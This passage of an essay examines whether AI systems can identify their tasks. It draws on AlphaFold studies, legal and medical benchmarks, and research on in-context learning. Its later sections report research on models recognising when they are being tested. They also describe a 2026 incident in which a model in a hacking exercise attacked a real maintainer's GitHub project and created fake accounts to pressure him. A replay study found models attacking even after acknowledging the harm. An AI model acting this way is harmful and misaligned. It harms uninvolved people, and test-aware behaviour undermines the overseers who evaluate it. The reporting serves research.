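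The same article lists 17 things that people contribute to the success of a generative model, including the training data, the number of layers, the choice of problem and the wording of the prompt. It lists only one contribution by the machine, which is adjusting its parameters. This comparison is lopsided because adjusting parameters happens during training. It leaves out what the trained network does with a new input, which may be complicated and which nobody designed. The list of human contributions also mixes up building a system with posing a problem to it. People did not design their own brains or invent the language they think in, and nobody considers them less intelligent for that. The items that matter for task recognition are the few that somebody must supply again for each new problem, such as choosing it and putting it into words.

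Roitblat predicted that current models could report insights from the web but could not solve a problem that required an insight and that nobody had solved before. That prediction has already failed. Roitblat's example of an insight problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares of a chessboard with two opposite corners missing. Trying arrangements one by one would take very long, but it is easy to see that they can't once you notice that every domino covers one dark square and one light one, while the missing corners have the same colour. The proofs and counterexamples that AI systems found in late 2026 needed ideas that were not on the web. But mathematicians had posed those problems in exact terms decades earlier, so the results do not refute Roitblat's claim about posing problems.

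### What AlphaFold takes in and returns

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or *residues*, that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, takes the sequence of residues as input. It also uses an *alignment*, a collection of related sequences from other organisms lined up position by position. Two positions that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold returns a position in space for every atom and a confidence score for every residue. Its 2024 version, AlphaFold 3, also accepts DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, and predicts how they fit together with the protein. Researchers call programs that do this *co-folding models*.

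Nobody can predict a protein's structure by eye, so AlphaFold is compared with other programs and, ultimately, with laboratory experiments. CASP, a blind contest held every two years, asks entrants to predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' review, covers the 2024 round, in which 110 research groups took part. For single proteins, the median agreement with experiment has been above 90 out of 100 since 2020 and has almost stopped rising, probably because the experiments are no more exact than that. The *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* reports no incorrectly predicted folds among the single-protein targets. The top performer was an automatic server that combined AlphaFold with better alignments,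 whereas for most of the contest's history groups that let people intervene had beaten the automatic ones.

AlphaFold's predictions are still somewhat less accurate than a good experiment. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from the previous version, AlphaFold 2, with X-ray data. The main chain of a typical prediction was off by 1.0 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre). When two laboratories crystallise the same protein in different ways, their structures typically differ by 0.6 ångström. AlphaFold does much worse on RNA, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that deep learning still could not beat older methods on RNA in 2024.

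Biologists had framed the problem long before DeepMind took it up. It had a sequence as input, a structure as output and a hidden answer to compare the structure with, which is as close to Savage's small world as biology gets. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, thinks the company chose it because success would be easy to demonstrate, both to itself and to others. His comments appear in Randolph's August 2026 article, *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, which reports that the company has dissolved the team now that the job is largely done.

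The frame leaves things out, as the omelette table did. It assumes that a sequence has one shape worth predicting, although many proteins change shape as they work. It also assumes that evolution could have produced the sequence, because that is true of nearly all the training examples. When a user gives AlphaFold 3 a protein and a drug, it outputs a predicted structure of the two together and has no field for reporting that they don't bind. The closest it can come is to put the drug somewhere odd and give the result a low confidence score.

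### Binding sites that no longer bind

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested what happens when the last two assumptions fail. They took CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged residues in a pocket of the protein hold it in place. The researchers made three versions of the protein, each with different replacements for the 11 residues that touch ATP. In the first, all 11 became glycine, the smallest amino acid, so the pocket could no longer hold ATP. In the second, all became phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily and fills the pocket. In the third, they swapped each residue for one with roughly opposite properties.

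They then gave the altered proteins to four co-folding models: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. With the glycines, all four still placed ATP in the pocket as before. With the phenylalanines, some models shifted it slightly, but two left it entirely inside the pocket, which was now full, and several predicted structures had overlapping atoms. The swapped residues also made little difference.

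These may not all be mistakes, since no laboratory made the altered proteins. To check, Masters and colleagues ran physical simulations of ATP moving in and out of each pocket. In the unaltered protein, ATP was bound 61% of the time. With the glycines, it was still bound 42% of the time, so leaving ATP where it was is a defensible answer, and the glycine test is weak evidence of a failure. With the phenylalanines or the swapped residues, ATP was bound 0% of the time, so those two tests are strong evidence.

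Masters and colleagues found the same pattern when they made these alterations to 285 protein complexes from a standard collection and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. After each kind of alteration, AlphaFold 3 kept the small molecule in the same position in more than half of the complexes it had originally predicted correctly. The models did react to some changes. When the researchers altered glucose instead of the protein that binds it, adding methyl groups one at a time, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the glucose out of the pocket. Chai-1 ejected it after the first methyl group, which Masters and colleagues count as the expected response. But in their own simulation, glucose with one methyl group stayed bound 81% of the time, so Chai-1 may have ejected it too early.

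The alignment is a likely cause. Changing 11 of CDK2's roughly 300 residues doesn't affect which related sequences a search returns, so most of the model's input still describes proteins whose pockets work. This design makes sense for natural proteins, because close relatives nearly always fold alike. It fails here because Masters and colleagues have, in effect, asked a question about physics, but the input still looks like the usual question about evolution.

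A larger study supports this explanation. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, altered 200 proteins, replacing between 5% and 70% of the residues with ones chosen to do as much damage as possible. Even with 40% replaced, AlphaFold 3 on average predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. ESMFold, a less accurate program that uses no alignment, started to predict different folds much earlier, between 20% and 40%. Nobody tested the altered proteins in a laboratory, and some may well tolerate a few changes, but it's hard to believe that most would keep their fold with 40% of their residues replaced.

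Better models may respond better, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) tests predictions of how a protein's shape changes when a single residue is changed. Checked against measurements, AlphaFold 3 and the newer Boltz-2 have similarly limited accuracy, especially for the most disruptive changes. The benchmark paper *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* finds that the accuracy of co-folding models depends strongly on how similar a case is to their training data. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that DeepMind launched, said its own figures showed its new system more than doubling AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar cases in that benchmark. Those cases involve new proteins and drugs rather than sabotaged ones.

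### Proteins with two shapes

A single protein sequence can sometimes fold into very different shapes. Part of the bacterial protein RfaH is a bundle of helices until the protein attaches to the cell's transcription machinery and a particular stretch of DNA. That part then refolds into flat sheets and performs a second function. Lee and Porter (2026), in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, estimate that perhaps 4 to 5% of proteins switch folds like this.

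Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, collected 92 fold-switching proteins for which laboratories had determined both shapes. They ran AlphaFold 2 in several modes, including two that vary the sequence alignment to produce alternative shapes, and ran AlphaFold 3 with as many of the relevant binding partners as its server would accept. Out of more than 280,000 predictions, they found both shapes for only 32 of the 92 proteins. With AlphaFold 3, they found both for seven, even though a binding partner should indicate which shape to predict.

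Most of these structures were probably in the training data, so memorisation may partly explain even the successes. Chakravarty and colleagues therefore tested AlphaFold on seven fold-switching proteins whose second shape became known only after training. It found the second shape of one. Seven is a small sample, but Lee and Porter report that CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that other researchers retrained after removing all the alternative shapes, also consistently failed on fold switchers. CFold did predict 57% of the alternatives correctly, mostly where a protein had bent or rearranged locally, so the architecture could learn to predict some alternative shapes without having seen them.

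*What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, November 2026) found a similar mixture in Boltz-2. Co-folding models start with atoms in random positions and remove the randomness step by step. Hasyim's method returns a completed run to an intermediate step, changes the random part slightly and runs the model to the end again. Repeating this thousands of times, with a bias towards rare results, maps all the shapes the model can produce and the probability it assigns to each. For EF-Tu, a protein with parts that open and close, Boltz-2 could produce compact, half-open and open shapes, and the half-open one was far from anything in its training data. But it still gave too much weight to shapes familiar from crystal structures. Hasyim's conclusion, that the model has learned some physics and memorised some structures, is more favourable than those of most earlier studies.

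### What the confidence score can detect

AlphaFold has one ability that looks a little like task recognition. During training, a part of the network learned to predict how closely each residue would match the laboratory structure, as *Fold or flop* explains. The result is a score from 0 to 100. Nobody wrote rules for when AlphaFold should be unsure. It learned this from examples, with the architecture fixed, and for ordinary proteins it learned it well. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reports that the score closely tracked real accuracy on more than 10,000 protein chains that AlphaFold had not trained on. Terwilliger and colleagues' later comparison shows how useful it is, and where it stops being useful:

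| Confidence score | Median error in position (ångströms) | Residues off by more than 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |

A biologist who ignores residues with a confidence score below 70 will avoid most of the bad predictions. But even among residues scoring above 90, one in ten is seriously misplaced.

The confidence score is much less reliable when a protein doesn't fit the assumptions built into the task. AlphaFold 3's overall confidence fell only slowly as Feldman and colleagues replaced more residues. With 20% of the residues replaced by harmful ones, it averaged 0.62, and users commonly treat 0.6 as high. For fold switchers, AlphaFold 2's scores were actively misleading. One method that varies the alignment found the second shape of 18 proteins, but only seven when Chakravarty and colleagues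 kept just the high-confidence predictions. About 30% of that method's structures matched neither real shape, and nearly 70% of those it ranked highest matched neither.

Feldman and colleagues also found that AlphaFold 3 is more confident when its training data include a protein of similar shape, with a correlation of 0.39, and suggest that its confidence score partly measures familiarity. But if AlphaFold 3 is in fact more accurate on familiar shapes, a well-calibrated confidence score should be higher for them. They also found that AlphaFold 3 picks the best of its five attempts only about a quarter of the time, but choosing the wrong one lowers the similarity score by only 0.01 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the five are usually almost interchangeable.

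The evidence from altered and fold-switching proteins is harder to explain away. The confidence score was trained to estimate how closely a prediction matches the structure in the database, and it does this well. But when a protein has two shapes, somebody needs to ask whether a single correct structure exists. A low score may alert a biologist to a doubtful case, but it doesn't identify which assumption has failed, and fold switchers often don't get low scores.

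### Legal drafting

Legal work has no database of correct answers like the Protein Data Bank, so comparisons between AI and lawyers depend on who writes the questions and who marks the answers. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, ran one of the first independent comparisons in February 2025, using tasks from law firms and answers from practising lawyers as a baseline. The AI products did better than the lawyers at summarising documents and answering questions about them. At redlining, which means marking up proposed changes to a contract, the lawyers scored roughly 80% and the best product 65%. In a second report that October, on legal research, the AI systems scored between 74% and 78% overall and the lawyers 69%.

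The closest test of legal drafting is *Benchmarking Humans & AI in Contract Drafting*, which Guo and colleagues published in September 2025. They set 30 drafting tasks and asked whether each result was reliable enough to use as a first draft. The lawyers' drafts passed 57% of the time on average, and the best lawyer's passed 70% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 73% of the time, only narrowly ahead of the best lawyer, so it would be an exaggeration to call the systems of 2025 "superhuman".

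Those tasks came with instructions, so somebody had already decided that the client needed a contract and roughly what should be in it. But Guo and colleagues included some requests that carried a serious legal risk, where a careful lawyer would warn the client as well as write the clause. Specialised legal tools gave an explicit warning in 83% of their drafts, general-purpose models in 55%, and the human lawyers in none. Perhaps the lawyers thought the test only required a draft, and would have phoned a real client about the risk. Even so, the result doesn't fit the view that people look beyond the task and machines don't.

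Questions with a false premise are a more direct test. *Hallucination-Free?*, by Magesh and colleagues (2025), tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 questions. These tools search a legal database and then use a language model to write an answer. One of the false-premise questions was why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 case in which the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage. Ginsburg had joined the majority. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI failed to correct the mistake and added more false information about the case.

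Across all kinds of question, the specialised tools gave false or misleading answers between 17% and 33% of the time. Most of these answers had nothing to do with false premises, so the figure mainly measures ordinary inaccuracy. Like the systems that tackled Erdős's problems, the tools combine several components, including a search and a model. A search for "Ginsburg" and "dissent" will find plenty of real dissents by Ginsburg, and a model instructed to answer from the documents it is given may do so. It's hard to tell whether the model failed to detect the false premise or the search results obscured the evidence against it.

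Magesh and colleagues tested these tools in 2024, and companies have since replaced the models inside them. But the example shows that a tool can retrieve real cases and still accept a question with a false premise. A junior lawyer who looked up *Obergefell* to summarise Ginsburg's dissent would find that she didn't dissent.

### Diagnosis

The claim that language models outperform professionals is stronger in medicine, at least on written cases. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (first released in December 2024), Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview on published cases, and later added real patients from an emergency department in Boston. Given only the notes from triage, when staff know least, the model named the right diagnosis or something very close to it for about two thirds of the patients. Two experienced physicians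 who read the same notes did so for about half.

A written case is already well framed, because a doctor has decided what to ask, what to examine and what to write down. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tried to remove some of this help by taking 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and hiding everything except a short opening description. To learn more, the AI system or physician being tested had to ask questions or order tests, and each test cost money. The best version of Microsoft's system got 85.5% of the cases right, while the 21 physicians who tried some of the same cases averaged 20%.

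The gap is so large partly because the physicians were generalists facing some of the strangest cases in medicine, and they couldn't look anything up or consult colleagues. But the result matters for Roitblat's argument, because choosing what to find out next is part of structuring a problem, and here the machine did it. Some of its success came from Microsoft's software, which had one model play a panel of five doctors. People had foreseen that the model might settle on a diagnosis too early, so they instructed it to have one of the doctors challenge whatever the others currently believed.

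The overall goal was still fixed. Every patient in the set had a definite and interesting disease, whereas most people who visit a doctor do not, and often the right decision is to wait or order nothing.

In 2025, Bedi and colleagues' *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* replaced the correct option in questions from a standard medical exam with "none of the other answers". A model that works out the diagnosis should notice that it is no longer listed, while one that has learned which options tend to go with which symptoms will choose something that looks right. All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, lost about 9 percentage points, and Llama 3.3, which doesn't, lost about 38. People also find questions of this form harder, so some drop would be expected from anyone. The variation among models is more informative, because it suggests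 that some are better than others at checking whether a question still makes sense.

Kim and colleagues, in *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning*, wrote 100 new questions, called mARC-QA, that exploit people's well-known tendency to stick with a method that has solved several problems, even after an easier or better one appears. Each question has a detail that points strongly to a textbook answer and another that rules it out. The questions were designed to fool machines, but physicians also missed many of them, averaging about 66%. The models, including o1 and Gemini, did clearly worse and were overconfident in their wrong answers, as AlphaFold is with fold switchers.

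In practice, patients often describe their own cases. In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Bean and colleagues at Oxford asked 1,298 members of the public in Britain to read about a medical situation, such as a sudden terrible headache, and say what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some could talk to one of three language models, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the full description directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than the other group.

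Participants left out important symptoms and didn't always take up the model's correct suggestions. The models' answers also varied unpredictably with small differences in wording. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would have asked how suddenly the headache began, because patients can't be expected to know which details matter. The three models, all from 2024, had no software like Microsoft's to make them ask for missing details.

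This fits what Roitblat says about an earlier trial, in which Goh and colleagues gave physicians written cases to diagnose. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, barely more than the 74% of those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Roitblat points out that the researchers had carefully developed the prompt for GPT-4 alone, while the physicians had to write their own in a few minutes, and concludes that the prompt writer supplied the difference in intelligence. That conclusion is too strong, because the researchers wrote one prompt for all the cases and it didn't contain any diagnoses. The physicians may also have seen the right answer and rejected it. The two trials do show that a model's score on a well-described case is a poor guide to how it will do when somebody else has to describe the case.

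### Asking for something else

AlphaFold accepts only molecules as input. To find out whether a protein has more than one shape, or whether a drug will bind at all, a user has to run it repeatedly and interpret the results. If it puts ATP into a pocket full of phenylalanine, rewording the request could not have prevented it. To answer a different question, a laboratory has to train a different model, as with CFold, or build a new method around an existing one, as Hasyim did.

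Users can ask a language model questions in words, including questions about their own requests. A lawyer can ask whether Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, and a patient can ask what else a doctor would want to know. If a model is asked to explain Ginsburg's nonexistent dissent and does so, it may not know that she joined the majority, or it may know and comply because someone asked. Researchers can tell these causes apart by also asking the same model directly whether she dissented. If it answers correctly but still explains the dissent on request, it has the knowledge needed to reject the false premise but doesn't use it unprompted. An instruction in the harness to check the premise might be enough to fix that, but AlphaFold can't take such an instruction.

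## Can a network with a fixed architecture learn to identify its task?

Unlike AlphaFold, a language model may receive a contract, a list of symptoms or the first half of a joke, and it usually treats each as the kind of text it is. No employee sorts its requests, as one did at the company with a hundred programs, so the network has to do the sorting itself. Researchers have learned a fair amount about how it does this.

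### Weighing up the possible tasks

OpenAI's GPT-3 was given the names Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi, each with a nationality, and then the words "Marie Curie was". It gave the highest probability to "Polish", although nobody had told it that the task was to name nationalities. This is called in-context learning. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes an account of how it works.

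In their account, a language model learns by predicting the next word in many documents, and it predicts better if it can identify the kind of document. A short biography typically gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that has identified a document as a biography can predict a nationality after the name. A list of names and nationalities shares only part of this pattern, but a model that has learned to identify a document's pattern can identify the list's too.

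Xie and colleagues describe this as Bayesian inference, which means starting with a probability for each possibility and adjusting it as evidence comes in. With "task" in place of their word "concept", the formula is

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | task, prompt) · p(task | prompt)

where the sum runs over every task the model has learned. The second factor is the probability that this is the task, given the examples in the prompt. The first is the probability of a particular output if it is. The model doesn't have to settle on one task, because its prediction is an average of what all the tasks predict, and the more probable tasks count for more.

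For example, a prompt might list numbers, each followed by "heads" or "tails". Task A is to continue a record of coin tosses, where each result has probability ½ whatever the number. Task B is to label even numbers "heads" and odd numbers "tails". Records of coin tosses are more common, so A has a starting probability, or *prior*, of 0.9 and B has 0.1. The prompt begins with 3 tails, 8 heads, 12 heads, 5 tails. Each of these labels is certain under B and has probability ½ under A.

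To update, we multiply each task's prior by the probability of the examples under that task, then rescale the results to add up to 1. After four examples, the product is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for B and 0.9 × (½)⁴ ≈ 0.056 for A, so B's probability is 0.1/0.156, or about 0.64. If the next number is 14, the probability of "heads" is 1 under B and ½ under A, so the weighted average is 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × ½ = 0.82.

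| Examples so far | Probability of task B | Probability that 14 gets "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Task C is to label numbers above 6 "heads" and all others "tails". It fits the four examples as well as B does, but if its prior is 0, its probability stays at 0, because 0 multiplied by anything is 0. If the fifth example is 9, labeled "heads", which is impossible under B, then B's probability also drops to 0 and only A is left. The model now assigns probability 1 to coin tosses, even though the examples follow C's rule perfectly. The examples also give no sign of a mistake, because under A this sequence of labels is as likely as any other.

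Xie and colleagues state that their proof assumes the right task is among those the model has learned. They also tested what happens when it isn't. They generated 1,000 artificial documents from five hidden patterns and trained small networks on them. The networks could then continue a prompt correctly, and did so more often when the prompt contained more or longer examples. In-context learning failed when they trained a network on only one pattern, which leaves nothing to infer. It also failed when they trained on all five patterns but tested on five new ones.

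Accuracy depended on both the size and the design of the network. On the documents with the smallest vocabulary, a 4-layer transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) got 60% of answers right. A 12-layer transformer got 81% and a 16-layer one 85%, although those two predicted ordinary documents equally well. An LSTM, an older kind of network, got 96% with fewer parameters than any of the transformers, perhaps because it works somewhat like the process that generated the documents. So architecture can make task identification easier or harder to learn. But larger transformers did better than smaller ones, and according to premise 4, scaling a fixed architecture improves only performance inside frames.

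### Recognising an old task and learning a new one

That evidence does not separate identifying a task from carrying it out. A correct answer requires both, so larger transformers might have been better only at applying the pattern.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tried to separate two ways in which the examples in a prompt can help a model. If a prompt contains film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" at random, the model can't learn from the labels which reviews are favourable. It can still tell that the task is to judge whether a review is favourable, and then rely on what it learned in training. Pan and colleagues call this "task recognition". If the prompt instead labels favourable reviews "7" and unfavourable ones "3", the model has to learn a new code from the examples, which they call "task learning". Their "task recognition"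 is narrower than the ability the argument is about, and amounts to task identification.

In tests of three model families (GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT) on a wide range of classification tasks, task recognition alone was enough for fairly good performance, but only task learning improved with larger models and with more examples.

The finding that recognition did not improve with scale is consistent with premise 4. But two or three labelled reviews make it obvious that the task is to judge reviews, so small models may already have recognised the tasks about as well as possible, leaving no improvement for the test to detect. The finding that larger models were better at picking up codes that never appeared in their training is harder to reconcile with the premise, because they would have no such advantage if models could only choose from a fixed repertoire.

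Later work suggests that models do not always recognise their task, and that recognition depends on more than size. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) tested whether the labels in a prompt trigger a word for the task in the model. When a prompt paired Germany with Berlin and then gave Japan, "Berlin" triggered "capital", and "Red" next to "Apple" triggered "color". With film reviews, "negative" did not clearly trigger "sentiment", and for some datasets the models failed to recognise the task at all. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that recognition and learning compete during training, and that the more they compete, the worse in-context learning becomes. They combined two small models in a way that adapted to this competition, and the pair outperformed a single model with more than twice as many parameters. Scaling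 is therefore not the only way to improve these abilities. This leaves room for the view that something besides scaling is needed, though the combined models still had the same kind of architecture.

### Finding the task inside the network

If a network identifies its task before answering, some record of the task should exist in the activations between its input and output. Researchers have found such records and can move them from one prompt to another.

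A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each word, called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. Its *attention heads* carry information from one word to another. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes an experiment by Todd and colleagues (2024) on large models, including GPT-J. They recorded the outputs of a small set of attention heads while a model read several examples of a task, then added these outputs to form a "function vector". When they inserted this vector into the residual stream for an unrelated prompt, the model performed the task without seeing any examples. If the examples paired countries with capitals, for instance, the vector would contain something like the instruction to name a capital, but not any particular country.

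In 2023 Hendel and colleagues found "task vectors", which do a similar job. According to *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), researchers build a function vector from a few attention heads they have identified as important and average it over many prompts, whereas they read a task vector directly from the residual stream.

These task vectors show that the network represents the task at least partly separately from the input. No engineer designed that separation, but transformers may develop it easily. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that task vectors arise naturally even in very simple transformers.

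However, both kinds of vector work mainly at certain places in the prompt, such as the colon just before an answer is due, according to *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025). The network seems to assemble a portable version of the task when it needs one, rather than keeping one available throughout. The researchers also could not get function vectors to work at all on Google's Gemma 3 models.

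*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) provides the closest match to Xie's formula. The researchers trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes, 64 in one case. The transformers had to work out which process had produced a sequence and predict what came next. One part of the network, which the researchers named a "task recognition head", learned to identify the process. It produced a vector representing the probability of each process given the sequence so far, which is the second factor in the formula. Identifying one process among 64 takes 6 bits of information, and the information in the vector grew towards that maximum during training. A network with a fixed architecture therefore learned, from prediction alone, to compute how probable each task was. However, this was a toy model, and nobody has shown that a commercial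 language model represents task probabilities this cleanly.

*AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that large language models don't strictly follow Bayes's rule. Someone who follows the rule can't expect new evidence to move their belief in a particular direction. After four examples, for instance, task B has a probability of 0.64. The next label will fit B with probability 0.82, which would raise B's probability to 0.78. Otherwise it falls to 0. The expected probability is therefore 0.82 × 0.78, which is still 0.64. According to the cited work, language models don't meet this condition. Xie and colleagues had already seen something similar in their small networks. The order of the examples makes no difference in the calculation above, but their networks' accuracy varied by 10 to 40% when they shuffled the same four examples. In-context learning is best read as an approximation of Bayes's rule.

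### Tasks outside the training data

Experiments since 2021 have shown that whether a model can identify a task it has not met depends on how varied its training is. Taken literally, the formula implies that it never can, so a model trained on five patterns could only ever identify those five.

Most of them use regression, where each task is a hidden rule that multiplies several input numbers by their own coefficients and adds up the results. The network sees a few inputs and outputs and has to predict the next output. Raventós and colleagues (2023) varied the number of different rules in training. With few rules, the network memorises them and treats every new prompt as one of them, but with enough rules it begins to solve ones it has never seen. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a later result by Lu and colleagues that places this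 switch, in a simplified setting, at the point where there are as many training rules as each rule has coefficients. Intuitively, if rules have ten coefficients and training includes only six rules, combinations of those six leave some directions of variation unexplored, so the network isn't trained to handle them. The 2025 paper found the same switch with more structured training rules, whatever rules it used for testing.

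The variety of training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) points out that a network trained on a thousand nearly identical tasks may learn a specialised trick that works only on similar tasks. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that sufficiently varied training lets a network handle tasks from regions that had zero probability in training, and reports the same pattern in experiments with transformers such as GPT-2. The network first learns what the tasks have in common, and then learns the differences much faster.

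This is consistent with the rule about task C, because that rule concerns the prior the network has learned, which can be wider than its list of training tasks. Someone who has seen many labelling rules based on parity, size and divisibility may give some credence to a rule they have never seen, because they have learned what labelling rules are like. Xie and colleagues' networks learned from only five patterns, which is too few to learn what patterns in general are like.

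These results count against premise 4, because richer training moved networks from recalling tasks to handling new ones with no change in architecture. A defender can fairly reply that the new tasks belong to a family the experimenters chose. Every rule in these experiments uses coefficients to turn numbers into a number. A network that has learned the whole family still has no way to recognise that somebody wanted the inputs sorted alphabetically. However, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a 2023 survey, mentions transformers that generalised to whole new classes of functions, so networks are not always limited to the family they were trained on. In all these studies, though, each prompt contains only correct examples, all from a single task that has an answer.

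### Is this a test?

People usually know what kind of situation they are in as well as what task they are doing. The same question about capital cities may come from a quizmaster, a lost traveller or a bored child. Researchers studying whether language models recognise their situation have mostly focused on whether they can tell a test from real use, because safety tests are less informative if models can spot them.

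In the first systematic study, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 transcripts of models at work from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which were tests. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents.

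Needham and colleagues also asked people to judge the transcripts. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that the models' judgments correlated strongly with the people's, and that the signs of a test included the vocabulary of testing, a tool for submitting answers and oddly formal exchanges. The correlation means that models and people tended to suspect the same transcripts, but it doesn't show which of them was right more often. Both may have relied on clues that a more careful test designer would remove.

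Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer material, having 12 models judge 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, and the score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They chose the questions separately for each model because questions that work well on one can do little better than chance on another. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

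They also found a flaw in earlier work. Every model rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those written by other models. Overall, the identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores for real use, when it should have explained none. Some of the models' apparent ability to recognize real use may therefore come from recognizing another model's style. Li and colleagues partly corrected for this, and scores remained well above chance.

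*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) compared models of different sizes and found that the ability to recognize evaluations grows with size, following a power law. In Li and colleagues' results, the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google was also the best of its family, though new releases differ from old ones in more than size. Developers have little reason to want this ability and some reason to dislike it, so they probably didn't train it deliberately. This makes it a fairly clean example of scale improving the recognition of situations, which premise 4 says should not happen.

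The distinction between test prompts and real ones also exists inside the networks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate a fact from a network's internal numbers. In all six, a probe could separate the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, but Li and colleagues cite several studies in which strengthening or weakening the internal signal for "test" changed the model's behaviour, so at least some networks do use it.

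### Replaying a cyberattack

A serious incident in July 2026 showed in unusual detail how a model's grasp of its situation affects what it does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. To measure the model's full abilities, AISI had left it connected to the real internet and switched off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, security staff at the institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July.

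After Mythos 5 failed to get in by the intended routes, it noticed that a machine on the simulated network regularly contacted GitHub, where programmers share code. It wrongly concluded that a project there was part of the exercise and submitted malicious code to it. When the maintainer, a real person with no connection to the exercise, rejected the code, the model created fake accounts to press for approval. The maintainer refused again, and the model ran out of time (Infobae, *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real*, 2026).

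Mythos 5 mistook a stranger's project for part of its assignment, which appears to be a failure of task identification. If that were the whole explanation, telling the model the truth should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested this at AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation.

On long jobs, the harness periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary so that the model doesn't run out of context. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet connection was real. They then either let the model continue its task for up to 50 steps or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

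When the researchers asked Mythos 5 after about four edits, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when they let it carry on instead, it attacked in every run they observed, even with the information from all 16 edits. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 was an extreme case, but six of the seven models in this comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they answered that doing so would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question's wording. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

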